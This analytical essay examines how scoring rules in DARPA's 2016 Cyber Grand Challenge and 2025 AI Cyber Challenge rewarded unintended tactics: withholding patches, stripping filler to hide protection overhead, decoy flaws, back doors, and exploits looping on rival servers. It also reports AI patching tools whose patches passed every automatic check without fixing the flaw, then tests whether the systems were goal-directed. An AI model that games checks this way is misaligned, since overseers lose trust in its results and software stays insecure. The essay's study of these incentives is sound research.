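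Services also stayed live long enough to favour patching more than teams could have known. DARPA had promised at least ten rounds, but according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, every service was live for at least 15. A team that planned for ten would have underestimated how long a patch had to make up for its downtime.

Price and colleagues describe how three unnamed teams handled patching. One team generally replaced a service only after signs that a rival had broken into it, which is close to the best policy in the table. But its system left the replacement running even if the organisers reported an availability of zero. The team explained that it had, at the last minute, removed the code for handling poor availability. Another team replaced half of its services whether or not anyone had attacked them. The organisers conclude that several teams lost points by patching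 services that no rival ever exploited.

### One service on which most patches failed

Reacting to an attack also requires a patch that works. CROMU_00055, a small file server, was one of the first services that rivals exploited. Rogers, who wrote it for the contest, rated its flaw easy to find, easy to fix and hard to exploit. The program adds one to a length stored in a single byte, so a length of 255 becomes 0 and the program reserves too little memory for the data.

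Crspy, Mayhem and Mechanical Phish all had working exploits by round 2. The archive's list of attacks shows what happened to each system's copy up to round 10:

- Xandra's was down for patching in round 2, and no attack on it succeeded afterwards.
- Galactica's and Jima's were also down in round 2, but rivals exploited both patched versions from round 3 onwards.
- Rubeus's was down in round 3, and Mechanical Phish exploited the patched version in rounds 4 and 5. Rubeus replaced it again, and no later attack succeeded.
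- Mechanical Phish's was down in round 3, and rivals exploited the patched version from round 4 onwards.
- Mayhem's was down in round 4, after two rounds of successful attacks. Rivals exploited the patched version from round 5 onwards.
- Crspy's stayed unpatched, and rivals exploited it in every round from round 2.

Six systems patched the service, but four of them got no lasting protection. Those four gave up a round's score and were then in the same position as Crspy, which had not patched. Mayhem's decision to patch was reasonable because two rivals were already exploiting the service, which would be live for at least another ten rounds. Mayhem would have gained points if the patch had worked. Instead, it lost a round to downtime and continued to lose 100 points a round.

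One service is too small a sample to tell how often patches failed in the rest of the contest. Across the whole game, rivals exploited Mechanical Phish's services far less often than Mayhem's, so Mechanical Phish's patches must have worked more often than this example suggests.

### How much depended on Mayhem's failure

Nighswander attributes the small number of exploited services partly to Mayhem's breakdown. Mayhem exploited ten services in the first 49 rounds, more than any other system, but only one more afterwards. If it had kept working, rivals would probably have faced more attacks in the second half and lost more points by leaving services unpatched. The later services may also have been harder to exploit, so it is hard to say how much difference this would have made.

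A working Mayhem would have changed the two baselines as well as the recalculations for Mechanical Phish. For example, if it had exploited five more services for 13 rounds each, and no other system had exploited them, the do-nothing baseline would have fallen by 6,500 points to 252,000. That is slightly below Mechanical Phish's actual score, but Mechanical Phish would probably have lost some points to the same exploits.

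## What else did the scoring rule reward that its designers had not wanted?

The organisers wanted teams to improve automated defence rather than look for weaknesses in the scoring. They penalised downtime to stop teams from constantly replacing programs, but Price and colleagues learned from interviews after the event that the penalty had also led some teams to postpone their patches, one of several responses the organisers had not intended.

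### General protections paid for with filler

The organisers wanted patches to correct the flaw itself. They thought that adding general protections throughout a program would only hide the flaw and would not advance the field. But they had decided not to dictate how teams repaired programs, so they did not ban these protections and relied on the availability term to penalise them. Protections throughout a program use more memory and processor time than a fix for one flaw, which adds a few instructions.

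The filler that the organisers had built into each program undermined this plan. It consisted of the PDF file and the code that calculated its checksum (a number used to detect changes in data). In the test sessions before the final, teams could learn that removing both freed memory and processor time that they could use for protections.

For example, suppose a program uses 100 units of processor time, 20 of them on the checksum. A team removes the checksum and adds protections that use 22 units, for a total of 102. The protections make the useful part of the program more than a quarter slower, but the official overhead is only 2%. That is within the free allowance of 5%, so the patch loses no availability after its downtime round.

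Price and colleagues found that many of the teams' replacements used significantly less memory and processor time than the organisers' reference versions. Some of the reduction came from removing filler, but Mechanical Phish also removed redundant instructions that the organisers' compiler settings had left in.

The security term also rewarded blocking an attack as much as fixing the flaw. If a protection shut the program down before an attacker could demonstrate control, the attack failed and the term stayed at 2.

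Some services were harder to protect this way. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CROMU 00095* warns that one service's flaw bypasses traditional stack protection, so automatic defences may be less effective. Flaws like this gave teams a reason to understand the program, which the availability term had failed to do. The organisers concluded that limits on availability alone cannot force teams to write targeted patches for small programs. A fixed amount of filler would matter much less in a large program.

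### Attacks without a working exploit

Because attacks carried no scoring penalty, a few teams launched generic ones whenever they had no working exploit. One team's version guessed a value from the organisers' secret data at random, and once guessed correctly.

A correct guess raised the evaluation term but was unlikely. If the secret data filled a standard memory page of 4,096 bytes, a random four-byte guess would match some part of it about once in a million attempts. A team that launched all ten permitted attacks at every target in every round would have made about 85,000 attempts, with roughly an 8% chance of one success. At 33 points per success, the expected gain was less than 3 points.

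The tactic may have lost this team more points than it gained. At least twice, its system replaced a working exploit with a generic attack, which failed in later rounds. Each rival it could no longer exploit was worth 17 or 33 points a round.

Generic attacks were probably more useful for distracting rivals, as Mayhem's crashing inputs were meant to do. The contest's records contain many failed attacks that might have been generic. Jima attacked at least five rivals through CROMU_00095 in round 2, and at least four of those attacks failed. Patches cannot explain the failures, because no replacement could be running before round 3. The log in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CROMU 00096* shows a similar pattern in round 4. But Jima's exploits may have been meant to work, and the results alone do not show whether they were.

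### Exploits that kept running after they had scored

One team wrote exploits that went into an endless loop on the victim's server after scoring. The loop used up processor time and slowed the victim's other services, which could lower their availability.

This was possible because of how the organisers measured speed. Processor time counts only a program's own work, so other busy programs on the same machine have little effect on it. Wall time also includes the time a program spends waiting to run.

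The attacking team earned nothing extra from the loop, but prizes depended on rank, so lowering a rival's score could still help. The organisers had limited the number of attacks per round to stop teams from overwhelming each other with traffic, but this did not protect against a single exploit that kept running.

Price and colleagues did not check whether the loops lowered anyone's score. They thought the tactic had merit because some teams had seriously slowed their own services by accident. Mechanical Phish lost nearly 5,000 points that way, and made things worse by withdrawing good patches. A victim of the loop could easily make the same mistake, because the loop slowed services other than the one under attack.

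### Decoys and back doors in published patches

Although rivals could examine every published replacement, Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team exploited a flaw another team had introduced by accident. They did find two kinds of deliberate flaw.

One team added a simple overflow to most of its replacement programs as a decoy. The overflow looked easy to exploit in common analysis tools, but on the contest's hardware the program behaved differently and never reached the faulty code. Several rivals launched exploits against it, which could not succeed. If they used these in place of exploits that would have worked, the decoy helped keep the team's security term at 2.

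Several systems must also have examined their rivals' patches, because the decoy existed only in replacement binaries. Team Shellphish knew of no team that ran heavy analysis on those patches, but finding a flaw this simple would not have required it.

The other deliberate flaw was a back door like Mechanical Phish's. If a rival had installed a patch containing it, the evaluation term of the team that made the patch would have risen. Several teams told the organisers they had added back doors, but no system installed a rival's back-doored program, so nobody scored from one.

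The organisers had expected back doors. Some teams had complained before the final that rivals might reuse their patches without doing the work, and Price and colleagues saw back doors as a way to discourage this. It is unclear whether back doors did discourage copying, since some teams may never have programmed their systems to copy patches.

### Did people or machines invent these tactics?

The available evidence suggests that people designed all of these tactics before the game. Price and colleagues attribute them to the teams and mention none that a system worked out during play. Their account relies partly on interviews, so it could miss something a team did not notice or mention.

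| Behaviour | What people probably decided beforehand | What the system did during the game |
|---|---|---|
| Removing filler to pay for protections | That the filler was unnecessary and how to remove it | Rewrote each new program |
| Generic attacks | The form of the attack and when to use it | Launched it when it had no working exploit |
| Endless loops | To add a loop after the scoring step | Ran it on rivals it could exploit |
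| Decoy flaw | The flaw and the difference in hardware that made it safe | Added it to most replacements |
| Back doors | The hidden access and how to use it | Added them to patches, but never got to use one |

The decoy is the clearest case of planned behaviour, because its designers had to know how the contest's hardware differed from ordinary analysis tools. The nearest thing to unplanned behaviour was one system's replacement of its working exploits with generic attacks, which lost its team points. The organisers suspected faulty logic.

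### What the organisers learned

Price and colleagues recommend testing a scoring rule against simple imaginary players, such as ones that do nothing, only defend, only attack or play at random. They had spent a lot of time on such analysis, which is partly why the qualifier gave zero for a patch that stopped none of the reference exploits and why the final penalised replacements.

The method should also have revealed the problem with withholding, which is visible in their own two-team example. But simple players like these would not have revealed the decoy or the endless loops. To find those, the organisers would have needed testers who tried to interfere with each other's machines and analysis tools.

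They also recommend publishing exactly what a contest measures. Their principle, "you get what you measure", works only if competitors know what the measurement is. The organisers could have said that they would count the processor cycles a program used while running its own code, but teams had to infer this from their practice results.

Publishing the measurements would have helped teams like Trail of Bits, which optimised for the wrong thing in the qualifier. But it probably would not have discouraged general protections, because it would have made the benefit of removing filler even easier to see.

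The designers advise against using wall time, which they had included to measure the effect of network filters, though hardly anyone used them. Small variations in scheduling or network traffic make a large difference to the measured time of a service that finishes quickly. The designers tried counting processor cycles on the filtering device instead, but the results varied too much while it ran on Linux. They eventually got repeatable wall times by moving all their infrastructure to FreeBSD and tuning it carefully, which took a lot of work.

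They also suggest that keeping the reference exploits might have shown more clearly how well the systems could patch. If a reference exploit had worked against every original binary in every round, the do-nothing baseline would have fallen from 258,500 points to 142,200, and a perfect patch would nearly always have been worthwhile. But reference exploits would not have discouraged general protections, which can block an exploit without fixing the flaw.

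### Was the rule at fault, or were the machines too weak?

The analyst who compiled the round-by-round scores still thought the design was sound. With no reference exploits, a team could score consistently well only if it had both a patch and an exploit, and producing both shows that a system understands the flaw. The analyst thought doing nothing scored well because the problem was hard and the systems were incomplete, and expected the difficulty to fade as the systems improved.

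This is a good defence of the rule with respect to withholding. If rivals had exploited 60 services instead of 20, for the same 13 rounds each, the do-nothing baseline would have been about 206,000 points. Most teams would then have had good reason to patch.

Better machines would have made withholding less attractive, but would not have removed the incentives for the other behaviours. An endless loop needs a working exploit, so stronger attackers could use it more often. A decoy attracts more attacks if more rivals study published patches, although a better system might recognise it. Removing filler was worthwhile however skilled the other teams were.

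### How DARPA scored its 2025 contest

DARPA ran a similar competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Its systems used large language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software written in C and Java. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) review the final, in which seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. The researchers include people from the winning team and from Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, so they had good access to the data but were not entirely independent.

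The formula is in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). For each project, known as a challenge, a team earned

score = accuracy multiplier × (crashing inputs + patches + report verdicts + bundles)

A crashing input demonstrates a flaw. A report verdict is a judgement on whether a bug report from the organisers is correct. A bundle links submissions that concern the same flaw. Most submissions were worth less the longer a team took:

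| Correct submission | Points if submitted immediately | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing input | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Report verdict | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle of a crashing input and a patch | 4 | 2 |

A bundle's value depended on when the team submitted the items in it, and including one of the organisers' reports could add up to 3 points. When it announced the guide, DARPA (2025) emphasised that patching a flaw was worth three times as much as finding one.

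To earn these points, a patch had to build, pass the project's functional tests and stop every known crashing input for at least one flaw, including inputs from the organisers and all the other teams. A team could earn the points without finding a crashing input itself.

Wrong submissions lowered the accuracy multiplier, which is

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. At 50% accuracy it lost about 6% of its points for the challenge, and at 25% it lost about 32%.

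This makes the penalty for a single mistake very small. Suppose a team has immediately submitted a crashing input, a patch and a bundle, all correct, for 12 points. One wrong patch lowers r to 0.75 and loses the team about 0.05 points, while a correct extra patch could earn up to 6. A guess is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 1% chance of being right. Nine wrong patches would lose the team 3.8 points, so the penalty mainly discourages large numbers of guesses.

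A wrong bundle lost a team more points, because the scoring rule subtracted its value. Zhang and colleagues give the maximum loss as 7 points. According to the guide, though, a bundle with any wrong link loses its extra points for a report, which would limit the loss to 4.

The formula has no term for downtime because the teams did not run live services. A patched program's speed did not affect the score either, although DARPA considered recognizing efficient patches separately. Teams could not attack each other, so they affected the value of each other's patches only by supplying inputs to test them.

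The 2025 contest had no break-even exploit rate, because a good patch earned the same whether or not anyone would ever have exploited the flaw. Withholding it lost 0.25 points an hour in a 12-hour challenge or 0.5 in a 6-hour one. The difference from 2016 showed when systems stopped working. In 2016, Mayhem broke down halfway through and still won. In 2025, Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems stopped after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases and earned nothing more. Team Atlanta's kept going and won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than second place.

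DARPA also handled undesirable patches differently than in 2016. The guide says the scoring might contain loopholes and threatens to disqualify teams that exploit them without addressing vulnerabilities. It also rules out unrealistic fixes that hide a problem, such as stopping a program from releasing the same piece of memory twice by never releasing any memory. The organisers planned to review patches after the round. In 2016, they had ruled out expert judgement because there were too many submissions, so they had to discourage general protections through the score.

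### What the teams held back in 2025

All seven teams submitted crashing inputs as soon as they could, because the inputs lost value over time and correct duplicates carried no accuracy penalty. They were more careful with patches because duplicates lowered accuracy, so four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover all the crashes they had found.

Some teams also delayed their patches deliberately:

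| Team | What it delayed | How long it waited | Value of a correct patch by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | Patches for flaws without a crashing input | At least 45 minutes | At most 5.6 to 5.8 |
| Shellphish | All patches | At least 60 minutes | At most 5.5 to 5.75 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Patches for flaws without a crashing input | Until halfway through the challenge | 4.5 |
| Lacrosse | Patches for flaws without a crashing input | Until 30 minutes before the deadline | About 3.2 |

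The values come from DARPA's formula for a patch worth 6 points at the start. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse were the only teams that attempted patches without a crashing input to test them on. They limited how many of these they submitted, which makes sense under the formula because it takes many mistakes to lose many points. The long delays are harder to justify, since waiting until halfway loses 1.5 points on a correct patch, while one wrong patch in the example above loses only 0.05.

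Accuracy decided second place. Without penalties, Theori would have scored 227.0 and Trail of Bits 220.0. The accuracy multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points and Trail of Bits' by 0.6, so Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Second place paid $3 million and third paid $1.5 million.

Only 31.7% of Theori's 63 counted patches were accurate, and its mistakes were concentrated in one or two challenges. Shellphish's 11 counted patches were all accurate but earned only 54.3 points, compared with Theori's 101.6. Faults in Shellphish's system also lost it points, so its lower score does not show that it was too cautious. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for crashing inputs, but a bug in its submission software held back patches and left it with 14.2 points for them.

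Teams were also cautious about judging the organisers' bug reports. Five of the 13 reports were false, but Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain never judged a report false, so they could not score on those five. Trail of Bits submitted one verdict and earned 1 point, while 42-b3yond-6ug judged all 13, got 10 right and earned 9.7. A team with other correct submissions on a challenge would usually have gained by guessing.

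The 2025 rule could still reward a patch that only hid a flaw, if it passed every test. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to two AI patching programs, both using a language model from early 2025, and had people review the patches that passed all the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, a general coding program, and 26 of 57 from a program specialised in security. Some patches put a fixed limit on an endless loop without correcting the error that made it endless.

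Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest might let systems attack each other's patches. That could expose more of these false fixes, but a patch's value would again depend partly on how good the other teams were at breaking it.

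## Was the decision layer goal-directed?

The decision layer of a cyber reasoning system chooses which patches and exploits to submit, and when. There are two obvious ways to describe what it was doing when it left a flaw unpatched.

One reading is that the decision layer was playing to win. It estimated what its rivals could do, predicted how a patch would affect the score, and acted accordingly. Mayhem's builders describe it this way. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* lists strategy as one of the system's three main components, with discovery and patching, and notes that anyone could secure a computer by cutting its network cable if uptime didn't matter. Brumley writes that "we had to make better decisions than our opponents", although his "we" could mean the people or the machine.

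The other view is that Mayhem applied a formula to a score. DARPA defined the score, ForAllSecure's programmers chose the warning signs, and Mayhem compared numbers. On this view, Mayhem withheld patches in the same sense that a satnav avoids a traffic jam.

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A chess engine also applies a formula to a score that people chose, and most people would say it is trying to win. The disagreement is about what a system needs, beyond a formula, to count as pursuing a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different results for the machines in this contest.

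### Which description predicts better?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compares ways of describing a system by how useful they are for predicting it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his account of two. From the physical stance, we predict a thing from its construction and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Dennett also described a design stance, in which we assume that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do. The paper leaves out this stance, which is often the best way to predict software.

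The paper discusses three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by saying that it wants to reach the ground, because that desire would not explain its curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case because "turn on the heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple and make the same predictions. A game-playing computer is much easier to describe by its goal. One part of the Go program AlphaGo picks moves without looking ahead, yet "it wants to win at Go" is far simpler than a list of the numbers inside it. The intentional stance can therefore be useful even for an entirely reactive system.

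The intentional stance is a poor way to predict what Mechanical Phish did. Someone who assumed that it wanted to win would have expected it to patch less once it became clear that few services were under attack. Knowing Shellphish's rule would have been enough to predict nearly every submission, apart from those caused by software faults. The do-nothing system is even easier to predict without assuming it has a goal.

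Mayhem is harder to judge because outsiders don't have its decision rule. If we assume it wanted points and understood the scoring, we correctly predict it would patch few services and avoid slow patches. We would also predict that it would patch quickly once a rival broke in, but successful attacks on its services lasted 7.7 rounds on average in the first half of the game. Mayhem may not have detected them, in which case the intentional stance still works if we attribute the right beliefs to Mayhem.

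Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two large families of explanations. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for achieving it. If both families are equally likely to begin with, then

P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the agents would have behaved in this way, and D is the same figure for the devices.

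One test compared device and agent explanations for a simulated object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the object ran in circles, the device explanation was overwhelmingly more likely. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times more likely. The agent explanation was also more likely when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. A system can pursue a goal badly, so the points Mechanical Phish lost through its strategy do not settle whether its decision layer was goal-directed.

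We can apply a simplified version of their formula to Mechanical Phish by treating each service as one choice, to patch or not. It patched all 78 services for which it had a working patch. For a device that always does the same thing, the formula gives this record a probability of 1/79. For an agent that wanted points and knew which services rivals would exploit, the probability is about 1 in 10²⁰, because patching would have been the wrong choice on at least 58 services. For an agent that wanted points but wrongly believed rivals would exploit most services, the probability is also 1/79, because it too would have patched all 78. The formula therefore gives a tie between this agent and the device, as with the thermostat.

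The do-nothing system ties in the same way if we assume it believes nobody will ever attack. This is a weakness of the test, because an observer who can attribute any belief to a system can make almost any behaviour look rational.

Mechanical Phish's rule for withdrawing patches helps to break the tie in favor of the device description. With 20 rounds left, a system that wanted points should withdraw a patch with an availability of 0.84 only if it expects rivals to exploit the original in fewer than about 23% of rounds. Shellphish expected rivals to exploit 70% of services. Even if each attack covered only half of the remaining rounds, the rate would be 35%, so an agent with Shellphish's beliefs would keep the patch. Mechanical Phish would withdraw it, because 0.84 is below its fixed limit of 0.85.

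### Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different consequences. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different prices if its customers became more sensitive to them. A rock that blocks a pipe because it happens to be the right size would not change if the pipe were wider.

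Their main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can try to go left or right, but has a 25% chance of slipping the wrong way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it tries to go right and 30% if it tries to go left. If the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse can learn this and starts trying to go left, then the cheese was the reason for its choice.

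Like the rock, the do-nothing system would have behaved the same way whatever happened, even if rivals had exploited every service. Its estimated score would have beaten five of the seven finalists, but only because the rules and the weakness of the attackers happened to suit it.

By this test, the thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it keeps switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The training process adapts to a new environment, but the finished policy usually doesn't.

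Mechanical Phish resembles the finished policy. Its patching rule did not depend on how many points patching would lose or how often rivals attacked, although Shellphish had considered both when choosing the rule. Mechanical Phish would pass the test only if considered together with Shellphish.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition to set out three conditions for what it calls functional agency, which concerns what a system does rather than whether it has experiences. Applying these conditions to Mayhem therefore would not show whether it had a mind.

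### How well does the score explain the behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It defines the measure as how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random.

To do this, they construct a range of imaginary players for the goal, from completely random to perfect. Each imaginary player achieves a certain average result and is otherwise as random as possible. The measure uses whichever of these players best predicts the real system:

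goal-directedness = average of [log(probability the player gave to the system's choice) − log(1/number of options)]

When there are several decisions, the score is the sum of their terms. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, as does the best-fitting player, and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a choice between two options.

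A perfectly reliable thermostat that can only choose "on" or "off" would also score 0.69 per decision. A chess engine with 30 legal moves could score up to 3.4 on a single move, so each move can provide much more evidence of a goal.

We can work out rough figures for patching policies. Suppose that each of the 82 services requires one choice at the start, to patch or never to patch. Patches work perfectly and lose 200 points. Rivals exploit 20 of the services if they are unpatched, for 13 rounds each, which loses 1,300 points. Suppose also that some signal shows which 20 are in danger. These are the scores per decision:

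| Policy | If the model includes the signal | If the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only the 20 services in danger | 0.69 | Not possible |
| Always patch | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Never patch | 0.02 | 0.69 |

With the signal included, neither simple policy looks goal-directed, because neither uses information that would improve its results. Without the signal, always patching gets the maximum score because it is the best possible policy. Never patching is the worst possible policy, but it gets the same score because the measure counts consistently bad choices as just as goal-directed as consistently good ones. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases, which would distinguish the do-nothing system from Mechanical Phish.

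Mechanical Phish's measured goal-directedness depends more on the choice of model than on its behaviour. The system received crash signals and did not use them for patching. Its goal-directedness is close to zero if we count those signals as information available to its decision layer, and at the maximum if we don't. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes, and this is an extreme example.

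Mayhem's result also depends on the model. If the model includes the signal, Mayhem could reach 0.69 only by patching all 20 services in danger and no others. If its ten patches all went to services in danger, it would score about 0.04, because the other ten would be unpatched. This treats every service that appeared after Mayhem broke down as a choice not to patch, so it may understate how well Mayhem chose while it was working. If Mayhem spread its patches evenly over services in danger and safe ones, it would score about 0.01. If the model leaves the signal out, Mayhem would score about 0.32, but because it mostly made the worse choice. DARPA's public data could narrow this down, because they show which services were down for patching and which rivals exploited, but they don't show what information Mayhem had when it made each choice.

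*Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes an experiment in which a simulated player on a grid had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the area from one square to four, the measured goal-directedness of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when a goal is easier, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a system that did nothing would have come third, so Mayhem's winning score is poor evidence that its decision layer was pursuing the score.

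*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It also criticises attempts to find goals inside a system, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The figures for Mechanical Phish support part of this view, since the same 78 decisions can get the lowest or the highest marks. Kenton and colleagues also admit that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a model includes. But their test at least involves an experiment, in which the effects of the system's actions are changed to see whether its behaviour changes.

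### What if the organisers had halved the downtime charge?

Suppose that in round 25, while Mayhem is still working, the organisers secretly change the scoring so that a service that is down for patching gets an availability of 0.5 for that round instead of 0. No exploit can reach the service, so its security term is 2, and it earns 100 points. A team that patches a secure service and has no exploit for it now loses 100 points instead of 200.

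Teams should respond by patching more readily. With ten rounds left, the new charge lowers the break-even exploit rate for a perfect patch from 0.20 to 0.10. A system that estimates a 15% chance per round of rivals exploiting a service should therefore patch, although it should have waited under the old charge.

The do-nothing system and Mechanical Phish would both behave exactly as before. Mechanical Phish's rule depended on the age of the service, whether it had an exploit ready, and the measured availability of a patch that was already running. The new availability of 0.5 is below the 85% limit but would not change its decisions, because Mechanical Phish must have ignored the round in which a service was down. Under the real rules, availability in that round was 0, and Mechanical Phish still kept most of its patches.

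If Mayhem used simple rules, such as "patch if the overhead is below 5% and a bug was easy to find", the charge would not affect its decisions. If it calculated expected scores with a fixed charge, it would keep using the old number. It would adapt only if it estimated the charge from the results of its own patches. Neither Brumley nor Rebert mentions anything like that, so Mayhem would probably not have changed either.

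To adapt, a system would need to detect the new charge. The organisers' interface did not describe the scoring rule, but it did report every team's total score in each round. A team that patched one service would score 100 points more than it expected. However, it would also gain 100 points if a rival stopped exploiting one of its services, and teams were not told directly when this happened. The system would have to compare the results of many patches to tell the two causes apart.

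Mechanical Phish would have had the best chance to notice a change in the scoring rule, because it sometimes replaced several services at once. Nine replacements in one round, as in round 2 of the real contest, would have produced 900 unexpected points. But its decision rule did not use that information. Mayhem replaced far fewer services, so it would have had much less evidence. Any system could also have watched its rivals' totals and published patches, but none of the builders describes a system that checked whether the scoring rule had changed.

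The system most likely to adapt is the simulated player in Bao and colleagues' experiments, which never competed. It measured the penalty for each patch once the patch was running. If that penalty included the round of downtime, the player would have measured the lower penalty the next time it patched.

This does not show that none of the finalists was an agent, since a team of people would not have changed its strategy either until somebody noticed the difference. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that agents know about when they choose their policies from changes that happen afterwards without their knowledge, and their definition is about the first kind. A secret change mainly tests whether a system monitors the rules.

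A fairer version would announce the change. For Mechanical Phish, this would mean telling Shellphish before the contest, because the system's rule had no input for the charge. Shellphish would probably have kept the same policy anyway, because a lower charge makes patching everything even more attractive at the 70% they expected. Patching everything would lose 100 points per service, compared with 140 for an ideal system that patched each service immediately after the first attack.

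Doubling the penalty for patching, for example by taking a patched service down for two rounds, would be a better test of Shellphish. Patching everything would then lose 400 points per service, compared with 350 for the ideal reactive system, and a team that calculated this might have changed its strategy. Kenton and colleagues' method needs a change like this, one that alters the best policy.

The announced version also separates the thermostat from the chess engine. A thermostat has no setting to indicate that its heater has become a cooler, but a programmer can change what counts as a win in a chess engine, and the engine will then find different moves without anyone choosing them. Mayhem resembled the chess engine if its code contained a number for the downtime penalty and editing that number would have changed its patching decisions. Otherwise, it was closer to the thermostat in this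 respect.

### Does taking account of opponents imply a goal?

Based on how quickly it found a bug, Mayhem estimated whether its rivals would find the same one. Making this estimate does not imply that Mayhem was trying to beat them.

A burglar alarm responds to burglars and may distinguish them from cats, but it would ring in the same way if the noise had no effect on burglars or attracted them. On Kenton and colleagues' account, it lacks sensitivity to the effects of its own actions. A rule such as "if a program crashes, patch it" can take account of opponents in the same limited way.

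Rivals kept exploiting the file server CROMU_00055 after Mayhem patched it, which provided a natural test of whether Mayhem was different. If Mayhem chose patches for their effects and could detect this failure, it should have lowered its confidence in similar patches. Neither Brumley nor Rebert says whether it did.

Mayhem's most opponent-aware behaviour was sending crashing inputs to provoke unnecessary patches. This relied on an assumption about how rivals would react, but Rebert's team made that assumption. All Mayhem had to do was send an input when it had a crash but no exploit.

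A system can also play well against opponents without considering them during the game. In rock, paper, scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. A machine that does this needs no information about its opponent, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it a goal-directedness of zero because its choices are completely random. The method used by Bao and colleagues can work out a good action for every situation in advance. A machine that looked up those actions would use the results of a detailed analysis of its opponent without doing any analysis itself.

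The mouse in *Discovering Agents* pursues cheese with no opponent, so taking account of opponents isn't necessary for having a goal, and it isn't enough either. A system that predicted how a rival would respond to each of its options, and chose between them on that basis, would give better evidence of having a goal. Shellphish did some of this reasoning about stolen exploits, but they did it before the contest and then programmed Mechanical Phish to attack "as soon and as frequently as possible".

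### Was it an optimiser at all?

Mechanical Phish's decision layer submitted the first available patch on a fixed list, at a fixed time. It never estimated the score of patching a service or leaving it alone, so the label "bounded optimiser" doesn't fit it any better than "goal-directed agent". A bounded optimiser compares options by their likely scores and looks for the highest score it can find with limited time and information.

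The Shellphish team did the optimising before the final, and Mechanical Phish carried out the strategy they chose. Its decision layer is therefore best described as a *fixed policy* rather than an agent or an optimiser.

Other parts of Mechanical Phish were less constrained. Its scheduler, Meister, prioritized analysis jobs based on the state of the game and stopped less important jobs to make room for urgent ones. But Meister only allocated the system's 64 computers and did not decide whether to patch.

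Mayhem did at least some optimising during the game by comparing candidate patches for each program. It also tried to give more computing power to programs in which it kept finding bugs. Whether it optimised when deciding to patch at all is less clear. It did if it compared the expected loss from overhead with the expected loss from an attack. If it only checked two thresholds, it was following a fixed policy with more inputs than Mechanical Phish's.

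The useful distinction is between a program that chooses its actions by working out their likely results and one that follows rules people worked out in advance. Having fixed code does not separate the two, since a chess engine's code does not change during a game either. Many programs fall between these extremes. Mechanical Phish is close to the second, and Mayhem is probably somewhere in the middle.

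### Results of the four tests

| Test | Do-nothing system | Mechanical Phish | Mayhem | Thermostat | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: does assuming a goal help us predict it? | No | Very little, since its rule is public | Yes, for people who don't know its rule | Borderline | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues: is it better described as an agent or a device? | Device, unless we invent beliefs for it | Device, mainly because of how it withdrew patches | Uncertain | Borderline | Agent |
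| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | No | No, but it would together with Shellphish | Uncertain | No, but it would together with its designers | Yes, if told the new rules |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how well does the goal explain its choices? | 0.02 or 0.69, depending on the model | 0.02 or 0.69, depending on the model | At most about 0.04, or about 0.32, depending on the model | Up to 0.69 per decision | Up to 3.4 per move with 30 options |

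Only one of the four results for Mayhem is fairly clear, and it depends on the observer not knowing Mayhem's patching rule. If ForAllSecure published the rule and it turned out to be short, the intentional stance would lose most of its advantage.

Three facts about Mayhem would settle most of the remaining questions. The most important is whether it calculated expected scores or used thresholds, because this determines whether it would have adapted to an announced change in the charge. The second is what it had observed about each service when it decided whether to patch, since Orseau and colleagues' test and MacDermott and colleagues' measure both compare a system's choices with its information. The third is whether its estimates changed during the game, for example after a patch failed or after many rounds without an attack.

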